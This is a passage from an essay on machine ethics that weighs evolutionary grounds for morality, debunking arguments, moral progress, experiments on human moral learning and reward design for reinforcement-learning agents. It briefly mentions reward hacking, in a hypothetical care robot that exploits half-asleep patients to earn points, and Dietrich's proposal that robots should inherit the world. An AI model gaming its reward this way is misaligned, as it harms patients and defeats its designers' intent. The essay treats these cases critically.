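2. To say that an agent ought to do something is to say that it would serve some goal or purpose.
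3. A machine gets its purpose from its makers, whose own goals come from evolution.
4. So a machine ought to have the ethics of the evolved creatures that made it.

One participant in online debates about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has argued that biology is the place to look for the origin of "ought". Physics and chemistry describe no goals, but organisms behave as though they had them, because those that sought food and avoided danger left more descendants. "Ought" must therefore have appeared somewhere between chemistry and psychology. On this view, a machine with ethical ideas ought to have its makers' ideas, just as an aircraft ought to reach its destination without crashing.

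David Hume raised the classic difficulty in 1739, when he observed that writers on morals tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the change. No set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that people evolved to resent unequal shares doesn't entail that a robot ought to divide biscuits equally. That conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that robots ought to do whatever people evolved to want. This premise looks doubtful, because people also seem to have evolved to want revenge.

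For a long time, many people thought belief in God supplied the missing premise. If God made nature, Elżanowski (2010) points out in *The Ethical Significance of Evolution*, the natural order could be expected to carry a moral message. Darwin removed that reason by replacing the designer with natural selection, which has no purpose. He did not base his own ethics on selection. He thought the progress of civilisation depended partly on a weakened form of selection among people, but also that refusing to help the helpless would damage the noblest part of human nature.

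The English philosopher Herbert Spencer believed that the same laws governed all living things, including human societies, and that they led to progress and happiness. He thought the fear of poverty spurred people on, which made it easy to conclude that those who failed to provide for themselves deserved to fail. G. E. Moore, a philosopher at Cambridge, attacked this way of thinking in 1903. He argued that goodness is a simple quality that nobody can define in terms of anything else, and called the attempt to define it in natural terms the *naturalistic fallacy*. His main evidence was that such definitions always leave a question open. If "good" just meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved society is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But someone who understands both terms can still doubt that a more evolved society is good.

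Moore's argument is weaker than it looks. People who knew what "water" meant could once wonder whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property even though the words differ in meaning. Elżanowski adds that Moore went too far in cutting ethics off from science, and mentions philosophers who think the naturalistic fallacy is little more than a breach of Hume's rule. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O. Anyone who claims that goodness is whatever selection favoured needs similar evidence, and also has to account for the fact that selection has favoured infanticide in some species.

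In the alignment debate, a reader asked the argument's defender whether evolution merely explains why humans have the "oughts" they have, or whether the preferences of evolved beings are the true morality. The defender replied that evolution only explains the "oughts". He or she uses "ought" as engineers do when they say that a bridge ought to have thicker beams, meaning that it will fall down otherwise, and deliberately sets aside the sense in which a moral demand has authority over someone who does not share the goal. This is a fair defence, but it reduces the conclusion to the claim that makers should give a machine their ethics if they want it to serve their aims, which is advice that a gang of kidnappers could also follow.

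The argument also treats two purposes as one. Its defender says that a machine should share its makers' goals, and also that its purpose is to promote their evolutionary fitness, meaning their success in leaving descendants. These purposes can conflict in a care home. If the patient who refuses her heart drug is 85, keeping her alive probably won't give anyone more descendants. A robot built to serve fitness would not intervene, which would horrify its makers.

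Another reader pointed out that humans have bred dogs for human purposes, which makes a dog more of a created thing than a wolf, but saw no moral difference between the two. If a breeder produces dogs to fight, his purpose explains what they are like, but it does not determine how they ought to behave or how he ought to treat them.

### Debunking moral beliefs

Evolution might also count against human moral beliefs. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim that a moral belief lacks support if selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature. If selection fixed a moral belief in a similar way, the fact that nearly everyone holds it is no evidence that it is true, and a machine that agreed with everyone would have the same problem.

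The best-known version is a dilemma that the philosopher Sharon Street published in 2006 against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone feels or thinks about them. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For instance, they care for their children and think they have a duty to. A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the moral truth.

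If the selection that shaped human values had no relation to moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those values had ended up near it. The realist may instead say that ancestors who could detect moral truths did better than those who could not. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a simpler alternative. Parents who felt strongly that they should look after their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not there was a moral truth to detect.

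Some realists reply that a third factor could connect evolved values with moral truth. David Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, starts from the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection would have led creatures to value what helps them survive, so their values would tend to match the truth even though neither caused the other. Critics object that he assumes a moral claim when all moral claims are in question. He can answer that nobody can defend eyesight without relying on the senses at some point either. Realists can also cite the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that people may have reached some moral beliefs, such as the belief in equal human dignity, by reasoning. This helps defend beliefs that seem to go against evolved inclinations, but is much less help with beliefs that fit them, such as the duty to one's children.

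Street herself avoids the problem by adopting anti-realism. She holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, and on what follows from those attitudes when they are consistent. Human values then have no independent truth to match, so there is no coincidence to explain. The drawback is that a thoroughly consistent creature with monstrous values would be making no mistake.

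The choice between moral realism and anti-realism affects how far human judgments can serve as a reference for machines. For a realist, the accuracy of those judgments is in doubt, and a machine that matched them perfectly could still be wrong. They are more useful to an anti-realist of Street's kind, who thinks that moral truths for humans depend on human attitudes. But even she would first correct those attitudes for inconsistency, so a raw survey of moral reactions would not be an adequate reference. The dilemma challenges moral beliefs in general. Philosophers also dispute whether debunking arguments can undermine some moral theories while sparing others, such as utilitarianism.

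### Could machines be less partial than people?

Some researchers see human evolution as a reason to base the standard for machines on something else. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) observes that people have to live with the competitive motives they evolved with, citing the failure of communist societies to create a "new man", but are free to choose the motives of machines. He counts xenophobia, along with sympathy and gratitude, among the social values that humans evolved. Xenophobia is apparently not indispensable, since bonobos are far less violent towards strangers than other chimpanzees. Hibbard would have intelligent machines value the long-term life satisfaction of all people and give priority to the least happy. He thinks giving them anger or jealousy would be very dangerous.

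The Andersons similarly say, in their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, that humans are far from ideal ethical reasoners, partly because they evolved to favour themselves and their own group. Machines need not have this bias, so people could teach them to be more ethical. In a 2007 article that Brown (2012) summarises, the Andersons apply this point to the fear that an ethical machine would "go rogue". They say people expect this because they know how humans behave, but humans evolved in competition with one another and machines did not.

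The Andersons credit the idea to the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who took it much further in 2001. He proposed that people should build robots with the better parts of human morality and without the worse, and then leave the world to them. One can accept his low opinion of human conduct without accepting the proposal. Even if the robots behaved better, the people they replaced might still have a claim to go on living. Natural selection would also be unlikely to produce a creature that simply gave up its place to its moral superiors.

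How much machines gain from having no evolutionary past depends on how people make them. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, mention job-screening programs that discriminated against women because they reproduced the decisions of human recruiters. A machine that learns from human choices can thus acquire partiality without having evolved it. Designed motives are also easier to change than human ones. The roboticist Alan Winfield reports in Poulsen and colleagues that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by altering less than one line of code.

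Some partiality is acceptable. A daughter visiting a care home does nothing wrong by sitting with her own mother instead of the loneliest resident, and her mother might be hurt if she were perfectly impartial. Condemning favouritism in a judge but allowing it in a daughter requires a view about when impartiality matters. Humans can form such views. Rosas thinks humans are biologically disposed to both impartial morality and egocentric bias, and he would give machines only the impartial morality. Since both dispositions evolved, his reason for choosing that one can't be that it evolved.

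So partiality is a reason not to design machines to match the average human, or to score them highly for behaving as humans do. It does not affect who counts as a moral agent, because a person who favours her friends is still a moral agent.

### Moral progress

Kenward and Sinclair argue that copying people's present values into machines could slow moral progress, even if those values are fairly good. Universal principles such as human rights are too general to settle whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, so engineers have to put in something more specific. People tend to trust machines that make the decisions they would make, and companies want people to trust their products. Moral machines will therefore tend to reflect the values already dominant among their users.

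Next, people will come to rely on machines for moral decisions. Kenward and Sinclair compare this with non-religious Jews who sometimes ask a rabbi to make a difficult medical decision for them, and with pilots who rely too heavily on autopilot. They add that consulting a machine could make people feel better about doing what they were going to do anyway. Historically, moral progress has come when a minority persuaded the majority by argument, example or self-sacrifice. As people hand over more decisions to machines, a minority has fewer left to influence. English employment law offers a precedent. Parts of it date from when employers were masters and employees servants, and they stayed in force after the relationship had changed because newer law built on them.

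Medical ethics has changed since 1900. A care robot built then and trained on the decisions of good doctors would probably have overridden many refusals of treatment that doctors now respect. Retraining it every few years would not be an easy remedy, because younger doctors would have learned their trade alongside the robot, and some of what it learned from them would be its own earlier advice.

Engineers could instead give machines values ahead of their time. Kenward and Sinclair see two problems with that. Prevailing norms have at least a sort of democratic legitimacy, whereas an engineer's choice among progressive values reflects the engineer's own outlook. People also tend to resent those who seem morally superior and to discount the opinions of outsiders, and a preachy machine would seem morally superior and be an outsider. Kenward and Sinclair expected machines to be poor persuaders,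 limited to offering sensible reasons. They wrote before chatbots were in wide use, and that expectation now looks like the weakest part of their case.

They also have to define progress without assuming the complete set of values that they think engineers lack. Under their Minimal Principle of Moral Progress, a change in values is progress if it changes people's behaviour in a way that makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering much less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. This is a sufficient condition, so other changes may be progress too. Their main example is the environment. Many people say they care about it a great deal but act as if they didn't, so a machine that copied their conduct would neglect it too.

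Kenward and Sinclair do not claim to know how serious the risk is, and few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote. Machines could plausibly slow moral change, but human institutions such as churches and courts have also slowed it, and reform still happened. A machine could slow it more if the same model advised millions of people at once, since dissenting views would have fewer places to start.

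### Taking the capacities as the standard

The best defence of the human benchmark applies it to moral abilities rather than moral content. A machine should be able to take another's perspective, foresee consequences, follow shared rules, and recognise that it has wronged someone. People use these abilities to think about cases such as refused tablets, but the machine need not agree with what they now think. Winfield supports part of this list for reasons unrelated to evolution. He is convinced that an agent can behave ethically only if it can represent itself and others and predict the results of their actions.

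This defence partly answers the worry about progress. Abolitionists had the same evolved capacities as slave owners but used them to reach a different view. A machine with those capacities could in principle do the same, unlike one with a table of approved answers. But the example of the slave owners shows that having the capacities does not guarantee using them well.

Selection also produced capacities that nobody would include in a standard for machines. People are good at bearing grudges, spotting outsiders and hiding what they have done. Even conscience is a mixed case. Boehm credited it with restraining people from theft and bullying, but in Pereira and Saptawijaya's account of his work it also serves as a "Machiavellian risk calculator" that helps its owner avoid punishment. All of these capacities evolved, and several helped people cooperate, so we can't use either fact to decide which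 capacities a machine should have.

Choosing whatever is typical of humans would not help. Elżanowski describes research in which people discuss imaginary dilemmas, such as whether a man who cannot afford a medicine may steal it to save his dying wife. Most adults reach a stage at which they care about mutual trust, or about doing their duty and maintaining the social order. Only a small minority go on to ask whether the norms themselves are justified. The studies measure what people say, which is not always how they decide. Still, a benchmark that covers only what most people do leaves out the capacity to question norms, on which moral reform seems to depend. Anyone who includes that capacity is choosing it for its value, since few people show it.

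To choose among evolved capacities, one therefore has to add a moral premise and a view of what the machine is for. The Minimal Principle could serve as such a premise. It would favour concern for distant strangers over a readiness to fear them, since the fear makes wars more likely. It does not help with the refused tablet, where nobody faces a catastrophe. For that case one might add that a competent adult is entitled to decide about her own body. The care robot then needs to be able to find out why she is refusing and to stop reminding her when she has made up her mind. It does not need the human readiness to punish. A robot that shared out a scarce drug among forty patients would need other abilities, above all the ability to ignore which patients had been nice to it.

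Even with such a premise for judging machines, human capacities are worth studying, because no one has a moral theory detailed enough to give the answer in every case a robot will meet. People cope with unforeseen cases fairly often, so the abilities they use are a sensible place to look for what a machine might need. Evolution provides evidence about which abilities have worked for creatures living together. An engineer could use that evidence as a reason to try building in guilt, for example, and then drop it if a machine without guilt turned out to treat its patients better.

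## How people learn morality by trial and error, and whether machines can

Besides guilt, an engineer might try to copy another evolved capacity, the ability to learn from how a decision turned out. A nurse who coaxes a reluctant patient into taking a drug will probably hesitate before coaxing the next one if the drug makes the patient ill. Selection presumably gave people this ability, but what they learn depends on what happens to them, so people with the same evolved capacities can arrive at different moral views. Machines can also learn from outcomes, using much the same arithmetic.

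### Prediction errors

A prediction error is the difference between how well a choice turned out and how well the learner expected it to turn out. The simplest learning rule adds part of that difference to the old value:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the nurse values coaxing at 0.5, and her learning rate is 0.2. If coaxing goes well, its value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If it goes badly the next time, the value falls to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48. The bad outcome moved the value further because by then she expected a good one more than she had at first. If the bad outcome had come first, she would have finished at 0.52, so recent experience counts for more than older experience.

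Psychologists usually assume that people favour the option with the higher value without choosing it every time. In a common formula, the chance that the nurse coaxes is

1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (value of coaxing − value of waiting)))

where τ sets how closely her choices follow the values. If τ is 5, coaxing is worth 0.6 and waiting 0.5, she coaxes about 62 per cent of the time. It helps that she sometimes picks the option she values less, since she might otherwise never find out that waiting works better than she thought.

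A model-free learner raises or lowers the value of an option directly from how past choices of it turned out. A model-based learner learns what causes what and chooses by predicting outcomes. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a friend who asks about her outfit. You tell her it is out of style, but before she can answer, she reads an unpleasant text message and becomes upset. A model-free learner will be less inclined to tell the truth next time, while a model-based learner may work out that the message upset her and keep telling the truth.

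Model-free learning takes little effort and works even when the learner has no idea why something went wrong, but it adapts slowly when circumstances change. Some people feel distress when they pretend to shoot someone with a fake gun, even though they know it is harmless. Psychologists take this as a sign of model-free learning, because the act has kept its negative value.

Learners can also differ in whether they learn about a kind of act or about a strategy for making decisions. Someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings, and is found out, might conclude that lying is a bad idea, a lesson that affects only her later lies. She might instead conclude that she shouldn't break rules for the sake of a good outcome, which could also affect what she thinks about animal experiments.

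### Learning which moral strategy to trust

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) tested whether people learn which decision strategy to use from the outcomes of their choices. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each faced 13 dilemmas, most of them adapted from historical events. In each dilemma, a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning the other. For example, a ferry is sinking, and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. A passenger can push him off, which will probably kill him, or leave him there while the people below drown.

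After each choice, participants read what happened next. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of two conditions. In one, cost-benefit choices always led to good outcomes overall and rule-following to bad ones. If a participant pushed the man, everyone else escaped, and if not, they all died. In the other condition, rule-following always worked out better. If a participant left the man alone, he stumbled and fell by himself, which cleared the ladder. If a participant pushed him, his foot caught and brought the ladder down with him.

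In the first experiment, the share of participants who chose the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8 per cent in the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent in the last when such choices led to good outcomes. When following rules led to good outcomes, the share fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent. Participants could not have made these shifts just by learning to say yes or no, because the cost-benefit option meant acting in eight of the dilemmas and refraining in the other five. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed also agreed more afterwards with general statements in favour of harming some people to help a larger number.

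Recent experience could affect any benchmark that uses human judgments as its reference. The two groups came from the same population and differed only in what they read during a study of about 22 minutes, yet by the end their choices were 24 percentage points apart. Similarly, a panel of nurses who had just lost a patient after respecting her refusal might give different reference answers from nurses who had not.

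The researchers also fitted several models of learning to each participant's choices. When cost-benefit reasoning led to better outcomes, a model in which people learn about strategies best explained the choices of 86 to 93 per cent of participants, depending on the experiment. When following rules led to better outcomes, that model best explained the choices of only 28 to 42 per cent, and most of the others seemed to learn whether to act or refrain. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there are many rules but only one cost-benefit strategy. For example, someone who learns from the ferry dilemma that killing is wrong gets no help with a later dilemma about buying stolen financial records to convict tax evaders.

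The evidence that the learning carried over to decisions about real money is weaker. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster, which is the cost-benefit option. The other supports conventional research. Participants who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity an average of £97.70, and the others gave it £86.73. The difference was barely statistically significant. The third experiment had more than twice as many participants and three donation decisions, but showed no clear effect across the whole group.

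It did find an effect among participants whose choices suggested that they had learned about strategies. The fourth experiment therefore tested for effects only among such participants. It found effects again, even though the donations came about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by another university. That makes it unlikely that participants were just trying to please the experimenters. However, the researchers identified the strategy learners from choices they made after the random assignment, so the strategy learners in one condition may have differed from those in the other, perhaps in ways that also affected their donations.

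Maier and colleagues conclude from their modelling that at most 5 per cent of people are strictly deontological, meaning that bad consequences would never make them abandon their rules. They suggest that everyone might be a "consequentialist learner", including people who insist on rules regardless of consequences. A deontologist could reply that giving way in an imaginary case after a run of disasters doesn't make someone a consequentialist. People also break promises under pressure while still believing they ought to keep them. But the experiments show that choosing the rule in a dilemma is poor evidence of a commitment to deontology, since about half the participants chose it in the first dilemma and nearly all of them then learned from outcomes.

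### How much people rely on each kind of learning

In the second experiment, participants came to predict better outcomes for whichever strategy had been working well, which suggests model-based learning. They felt no different about pretending to shoot someone, so there was no sign of model-free learning. But people may also predict bad outcomes for an option to justify disliking it, and the experiment could not rule this out.

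Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two kinds of learning lead to different choices. A runaway wagon carrying explosives and pathogens is approaching a junction. One track leads to a reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills 2 per cent of those who catch it. The other track is closed, and a colleague is working on it. Participants who want to obey the closure sign and protect the colleague would choose the reservoir, while those who want to minimise expected deaths would choose the closed track. On either track, there is a chance that nobody gets hurt. In 30 per cent of trials, the system that controls the junction sends the wagon down the track the participant did not choose.

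The two kinds of learning respond differently to these malfunctions. Suppose a participant chooses the reservoir, the system sends the wagon to the closed track by mistake, and the colleague escapes. Assume that all values start at 0, a good outcome counts as 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. A model-free learner credits the choice she made, so the value of choosing the reservoir rises to 0.2 and she chooses it again. A model-based learner credits the track the wagon reached, so the value of the closed track rises to 0.2. The wagon gets there 70 per cent of the time when she chooses that track and 30 per cent of the time when she chooses the reservoir. The choices are therefore worth 0.14 and 0.06, and she switches to the closed track.

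The 130 participants in the analysis each made 125 choices and showed signs of both kinds of learning. When the system had worked properly, they repeated their previous choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. After a malfunction, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 per cent, perhaps because the two kinds of learning had opposite effects. In a computational model, the average weight was 45 per cent for model-based learning and 55 per cent for model-free learning, but the weights varied widely between people.

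The effects were small. Good outcomes raised the odds of repeating a choice by a factor of 1.08, and the interaction that indicates model-based learning had an odds ratio of 1.09. Participants mostly stuck with their choice whatever happened. That was fairly reasonable, since the chances of a good outcome on each track drifted at random and one result was little help in predicting the next. The experiment is better evidence that both kinds of learning occur than that either strongly influences moral decisions. Because the dilemma never changed, participants may also have learned only which track to choose, or even which key to press, and nothing about moral strategies. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to vary the dilemma in later experiments.

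People may rely more on model-free learning when somebody else will suffer. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020), Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues gave participants a similar two-stage task, in which they chose between pictures to avoid painful electric shocks, for themselves in some blocks and for a stranger in others. The participant and the stranger each actually received a tenth of the shocks that the choices had earned them. In the 36 people analysed, model-based learning had a weight of 0.55 when they were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger.

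The difference came mainly from how participants reacted to hurting the stranger. They were more likely to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger, even if the harm was a fluke. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that automatically avoiding harmful acts could be useful in social life. They think it unlikely that participants simply made less effort for someone else, because participants would then have responded less to the stranger's good outcomes too, and they did not. But the researchers don't claim to have ruled out every explanation of this kind.

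The participants already knew that shocking a stranger was bad and only had to learn which pictures led to a shock. A quick aversion was no disadvantage in this task, since simulated learners of both kinds caused about the same number of shocks. A care robot that gave up every action that hurt someone would do worse, because it would soon stop giving injections.

### Railton's case for moral learning

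The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that general-purpose learning can produce much more than an aversion to causing pain. In *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017), he points out that "learning" is a success term. A child who comes to believe that whales are fish has not learned that, because it is false. An account of moral learning therefore needs a standard of success, and he looks for one that rival moral theories share. By that standard, moral thinking should be impartial, general and consistent, and should not rest on anyone's special authority. It should also guide thought and action, and treat harm and benefit to those affected as directly relevant.

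In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues that infants develop towards this standard without a special moral faculty. An infant depends on the people around her, so she needs to predict what they will do. By nine months, he says, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour, and they later recognise that others may want or believe different things from themselves. The need to predict accurately pushes them to represent other people's points of view, much as a foraging animal needs a map of the territory that doesn't depend on where the animal is standing.

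Such a map of the social world contains much of what people need to make moral judgments. A child who can tell an accident from an attack can make better predictions and judge whom to blame. Children who understand other minds better tend to form better relationships with their peers. By age three or four, children in a range of cultures question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. This is hard to explain if children learn morality only by absorbing what adults teach.

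Railton compares moral learning with language learning. Many linguists used to think that children must have an innate grammar because they hear too little speech to learn one. Programs have since acquired a good deal of grammar and meaning by building predictive models of large amounts of text. He suggests that machines could likewise extract the morally relevant features of situations from human interaction. They would not need feelings to do so. A machine could model what a patient wants and give her goals weight for their own sake when it compares possible actions.

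The argument needs the most support at that last step. Accurate prediction requires a model of what the patient wants, but not caring whether she gets it. A con artist also has an excellent model of other minds. Railton anticipates this objection and replies that a Machiavellian individual may exploit a community that shares knowledge, but a population of such individuals could not build one. Self-driving cars that pooled their data, for example, would learn to drive safely sooner than cars that kept it private for competitive advantage.

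This gives a group of learners a good reason to cooperate with one another, but much less reason to care about anyone who has nothing to teach them, such as a patient with dementia. Infants also start with more than curiosity. Railton reports that children in their second year try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. He treats this readiness to cooperate as part of the human capacity to learn. That may well be right, but natural selection could have given it to humans through kinship and reciprocity, whereas a machine will have it only if someone builds or trains it in. Railton therefore makes a stronger case that machines can learn to *recognise* what matters morally than that they will act on it.

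### Experiments in living

Whole societies may also learn by trial and error. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try "experiments of living", because practice shows the worth of a way of life. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has described ethics as a project that began tens of thousands of years ago, when small bands tried out rules to deal with conflicts caused by people not caring enough about one another. On his account, later generations kept or revised those rules depending on how well they dealt with such problems.

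Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, has treated Britain's abolition of slavery as an experiment of this kind. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would not work without the whip. After emancipation in the 1830s, many in Jamaica left the sugar estates to farm small plots of their own, and sugar production fell sharply. Their willingness to farm for themselves showed that the prediction was wrong, but the outcomes could not settle how much sugar was worth compared with freedom. A planter could call emancipation a failure because of the smaller sugar harvest, while a freed woman farming for her own family could call it a great success. Anderson stresses that power biases people's moral thinking, and that those who suffer under an institution have to take part in judging it.

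### Where the signal comes from

The learning rule also doesn't specify how good an outcome was, only how a learner should change a value once she has an outcome to compare it with. In a maze, the food determines how good the outcome was. In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, participants rated each outcome from −100 to 100, and the computational models used those ratings to calculate the prediction errors, so the learning signal came from the participants' own values.

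Suppose two nurses each coax a similar patient into taking a heart drug, and both patients stay well but feel humiliated. The first nurse cares mostly about health and rates the outcome 0.8. The second cares more about dignity and rates it −0.4. If both began with a value of 0 for coaxing and have a learning rate of 0.2, the first nurse's value rises to 0.16 and the second's falls to −0.08. After twenty such patients, the first will coax with confidence and the second will have nearly stopped. Both have learned well from the same events, and nothing in the learning rule shows that either was wrong.

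Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their method sidesteps the question of how people decide what a good outcome is. They add that learning can serve the greater good when people judge consequences impartially enough, as they think their participants did. People do not always do so. According to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the notice of a talk by Lieder, people who attend to how their actions affected distant others learn to give them more consideration, whereas those who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. Guided reflection on the most important consequences reduces this bias, but someone has to decide which consequences are important.

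People will also learn from feedback that has no moral basis. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, researchers made up arbitrary rules and used feedback to tell participants which behaviours were morally correct. Participants settled into a dominant response within 30 trials. Learning quickly from moral feedback could therefore help a person adapt to a decent institution or a corrupt one.

Even a fair rating of an outcome can be a poor guide to whether the decision was right. The passenger who pushes the man off the ladder could not have known that his foot would catch. If what she knew justified pushing him, the accident did not make it wrong. It should change her later decisions only if it shows that such plans fail more often than she had thought. In the fourth experiment, only 61 per cent of participants said the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had made the right decision.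 Real life is harder to learn from than the experiment, because outcomes are often late or ambiguous and people rarely find out what the other option would have led to.

Learners can move beyond their initial values, however. Many moral views depend on factual beliefs, as the defence of slavery did, and experience can correct those beliefs. Railton's criteria also provide an error signal that doesn't require a surprising outcome. A nurse may notice that she minds humiliation when it happens to her own mother but not when it happens to a patient, an inconsistency she can't easily defend. She could also become consistent by caring less about her mother's dignity, but her attachment to her mother, which natural selection helped to produce, usually prevents that. Human moral learning thus depends on evolved concerns as well as an evolved capacity to learn, and anyone who copies only the capacity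 into a machine has to find another source for the concerns.

### Rewards for machines

When machines learn by trial and error, the feedback usually comes from the designer. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation to collect as much reward as possible. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a growing tendency to treat morality as one more goal to express through the reward, so that standard training methods can teach it once designers have put numbers on moral good and evil.

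In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) favour a version of this approach. They place existing methods on a scale from rules that designers write in advance to learning with no stated moral principle. Rules are easy to inspect, but designers can't foresee every case. Pure learning adapts better but offers no guarantees. They therefore recommend combining the two, for example by training agents with *intrinsic rewards* based on a moral theory, so that a person specifies what counts as good and the agent learns how to behave.

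The helping game, in which helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, shows how such a reward could work. An agent that receives only its own payoff does better by refusing in any single meeting, whatever its partner does. Suppose the designer instead sets the reward at the agent's own payoff plus k times its partner's payoff:

| | k = 0 | k = 1/4 | k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
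| Only the agent helps | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Only the partner helps | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helping changes the agent's reward by 3k − 1, whatever its partner does, so the agent learns to help if k is greater than 1/3. It gets more by refusing when k is 1/4, and 0.5 more by helping when k is 1/2. This is Hamilton's rule again, with k, which the designer chose, in place of relatedness.

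Suppose the agent with k at 1/2 meets a partner who never helps. If the agent's estimate of the value of helping starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.1 after one attempt and 0.18 after two, and approaches 0.5. The value of refusing stays at 0. The agent therefore learns to keep helping, even though it loses 3 points every round and gets nothing back. A designer who dislikes this result could reward equality instead, but then the agent would get the same reward whether both sides help or neither does. She could also subtract 5 points whenever the agent refuses someone who helped it last time. This would protect partners who return help, but not a patient who can't.

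The last reward also lets an agent trade breaking a rule against other gains. An agent that loses 5 points for betraying a helper will still do it if it gains 6. Knoks and Slavkovik note that good and bad come in degrees, whereas right and wrong do not. A reward is a number, so it represents good and bad more naturally than right and wrong. A deontologist would rather remove forbidden acts from the agent's options. Tennant and colleagues include such constraints among their hybrid methods.

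The philosopher Julia Haas is more hopeful that work on human learning can help in designing moral machines. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, she proposes that reinforcement learning can explain human moral thinking. If so, it should be easier to translate human norms into a form a machine can use. She illustrates this with a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, in which an agent learns to balance monetary profit against fair dealing. Economists have studied the same trade-off in people. If people and machines both learn by adjusting values, a researcher could compare how much profit each will give up to be fair.

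Comparing how people and machines learn by trial and error would be informative, but a shared way of learning does not give them the same values. In a gridworld, the agent learns to deal fairly because it is rewarded for doing so, and it would learn to cheat just as readily if the designer rewarded cheating instead. The same is true of programs that evolve over many generations, because someone has to decide which ones count as successful.

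Designers can avoid writing the reward themselves by having people compare or rate the machine's answers, or by inferring a reward from how people behave. The first method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become a standard way to train language models. Both methods still depend on human values, either those of the raters or those of the people observed. Tennant and colleagues leave open who should decide which values a machine learns.

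A reward can also fail to reflect the reasons for an action. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders. She has understood the situation if she gives because people are dying, but not if she gives because most doctors have brown eyes or because she wants to look good, even though the donation helps just as much. A robot might leave a patient alone because she has made up her mind, or because its reward includes a small penalty for using the battery. Its behaviour would look the same in either case until someone installed a better battery and there was less need to save power. Knoks and Slavkovik add that "it maximised the reward" is not much of a justification when people ask why a machine acted as it did.

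### The cost of a machine's mistakes

Learning morality by trial and error involves making mistakes, which often harm other people. Suppose a care robot assigns a value of 0.5 to waiting when a patient refuses insulin, and 0.2 to calling a doctor. Each time waiting ends badly, its value falls by 20%. After four patients have been harmed, the value of waiting is 0.205, still higher than that of calling a doctor. It drops below 0.2, to 0.164, only after a fifth patient is harmed. A higher learning rate would spare some of those patients, but it would also make the robot overreact to chance outcomes.

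Defenders of machine learning can reply that the patients need not be real. A robot could face a million simulated refusals before it met anyone, and its worst mistakes would hurt nobody. People also learn from imagined harm. Maier and colleagues point out that children learn from stories in which characters suffer for their decisions, and the participants in their own research learned from disasters that never happened. Railton describes experiments in which a resting rat's brain replayed routes through a maze and constructed shortcuts the rat had never taken. Since children and rats don't have to learn only from real events, it would be odd to insist that a machine learn only from real victims.

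The reply works best where designers know enough to build an accurate simulation, as they may for the effects of a late dose of insulin. They know much less about how an elderly woman feels when a machine reminds her for the fourth time. If the simulated patients never mind reminders, the robot will learn to give too many. Tennant and colleagues list badly specified simulations among the risks of learned morality, along with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. A robot that earned a point for each tablet taken might discover that patients refuse less often when they are half asleep, and more simulated practice would make it better at exploiting this.

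Some learning with real patients therefore seems unavoidable, and the obvious precaution is to start where mistakes do little harm. A robot could decide alone about vitamins while a nurse approved its decisions about insulin. This practice will be useful if the robot learns to consider how much a refusal would harm the patient and how firmly she has made up her mind. If it learns only to accept refusals, it will be dangerous when it moves on to insulin. Its record with vitamins may not show which lesson it has learned, so its makers would need to test it on simulated refusals of more dangerous drugs before they let it decide about those alone.

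## How far human moral reasoning is utilitarian

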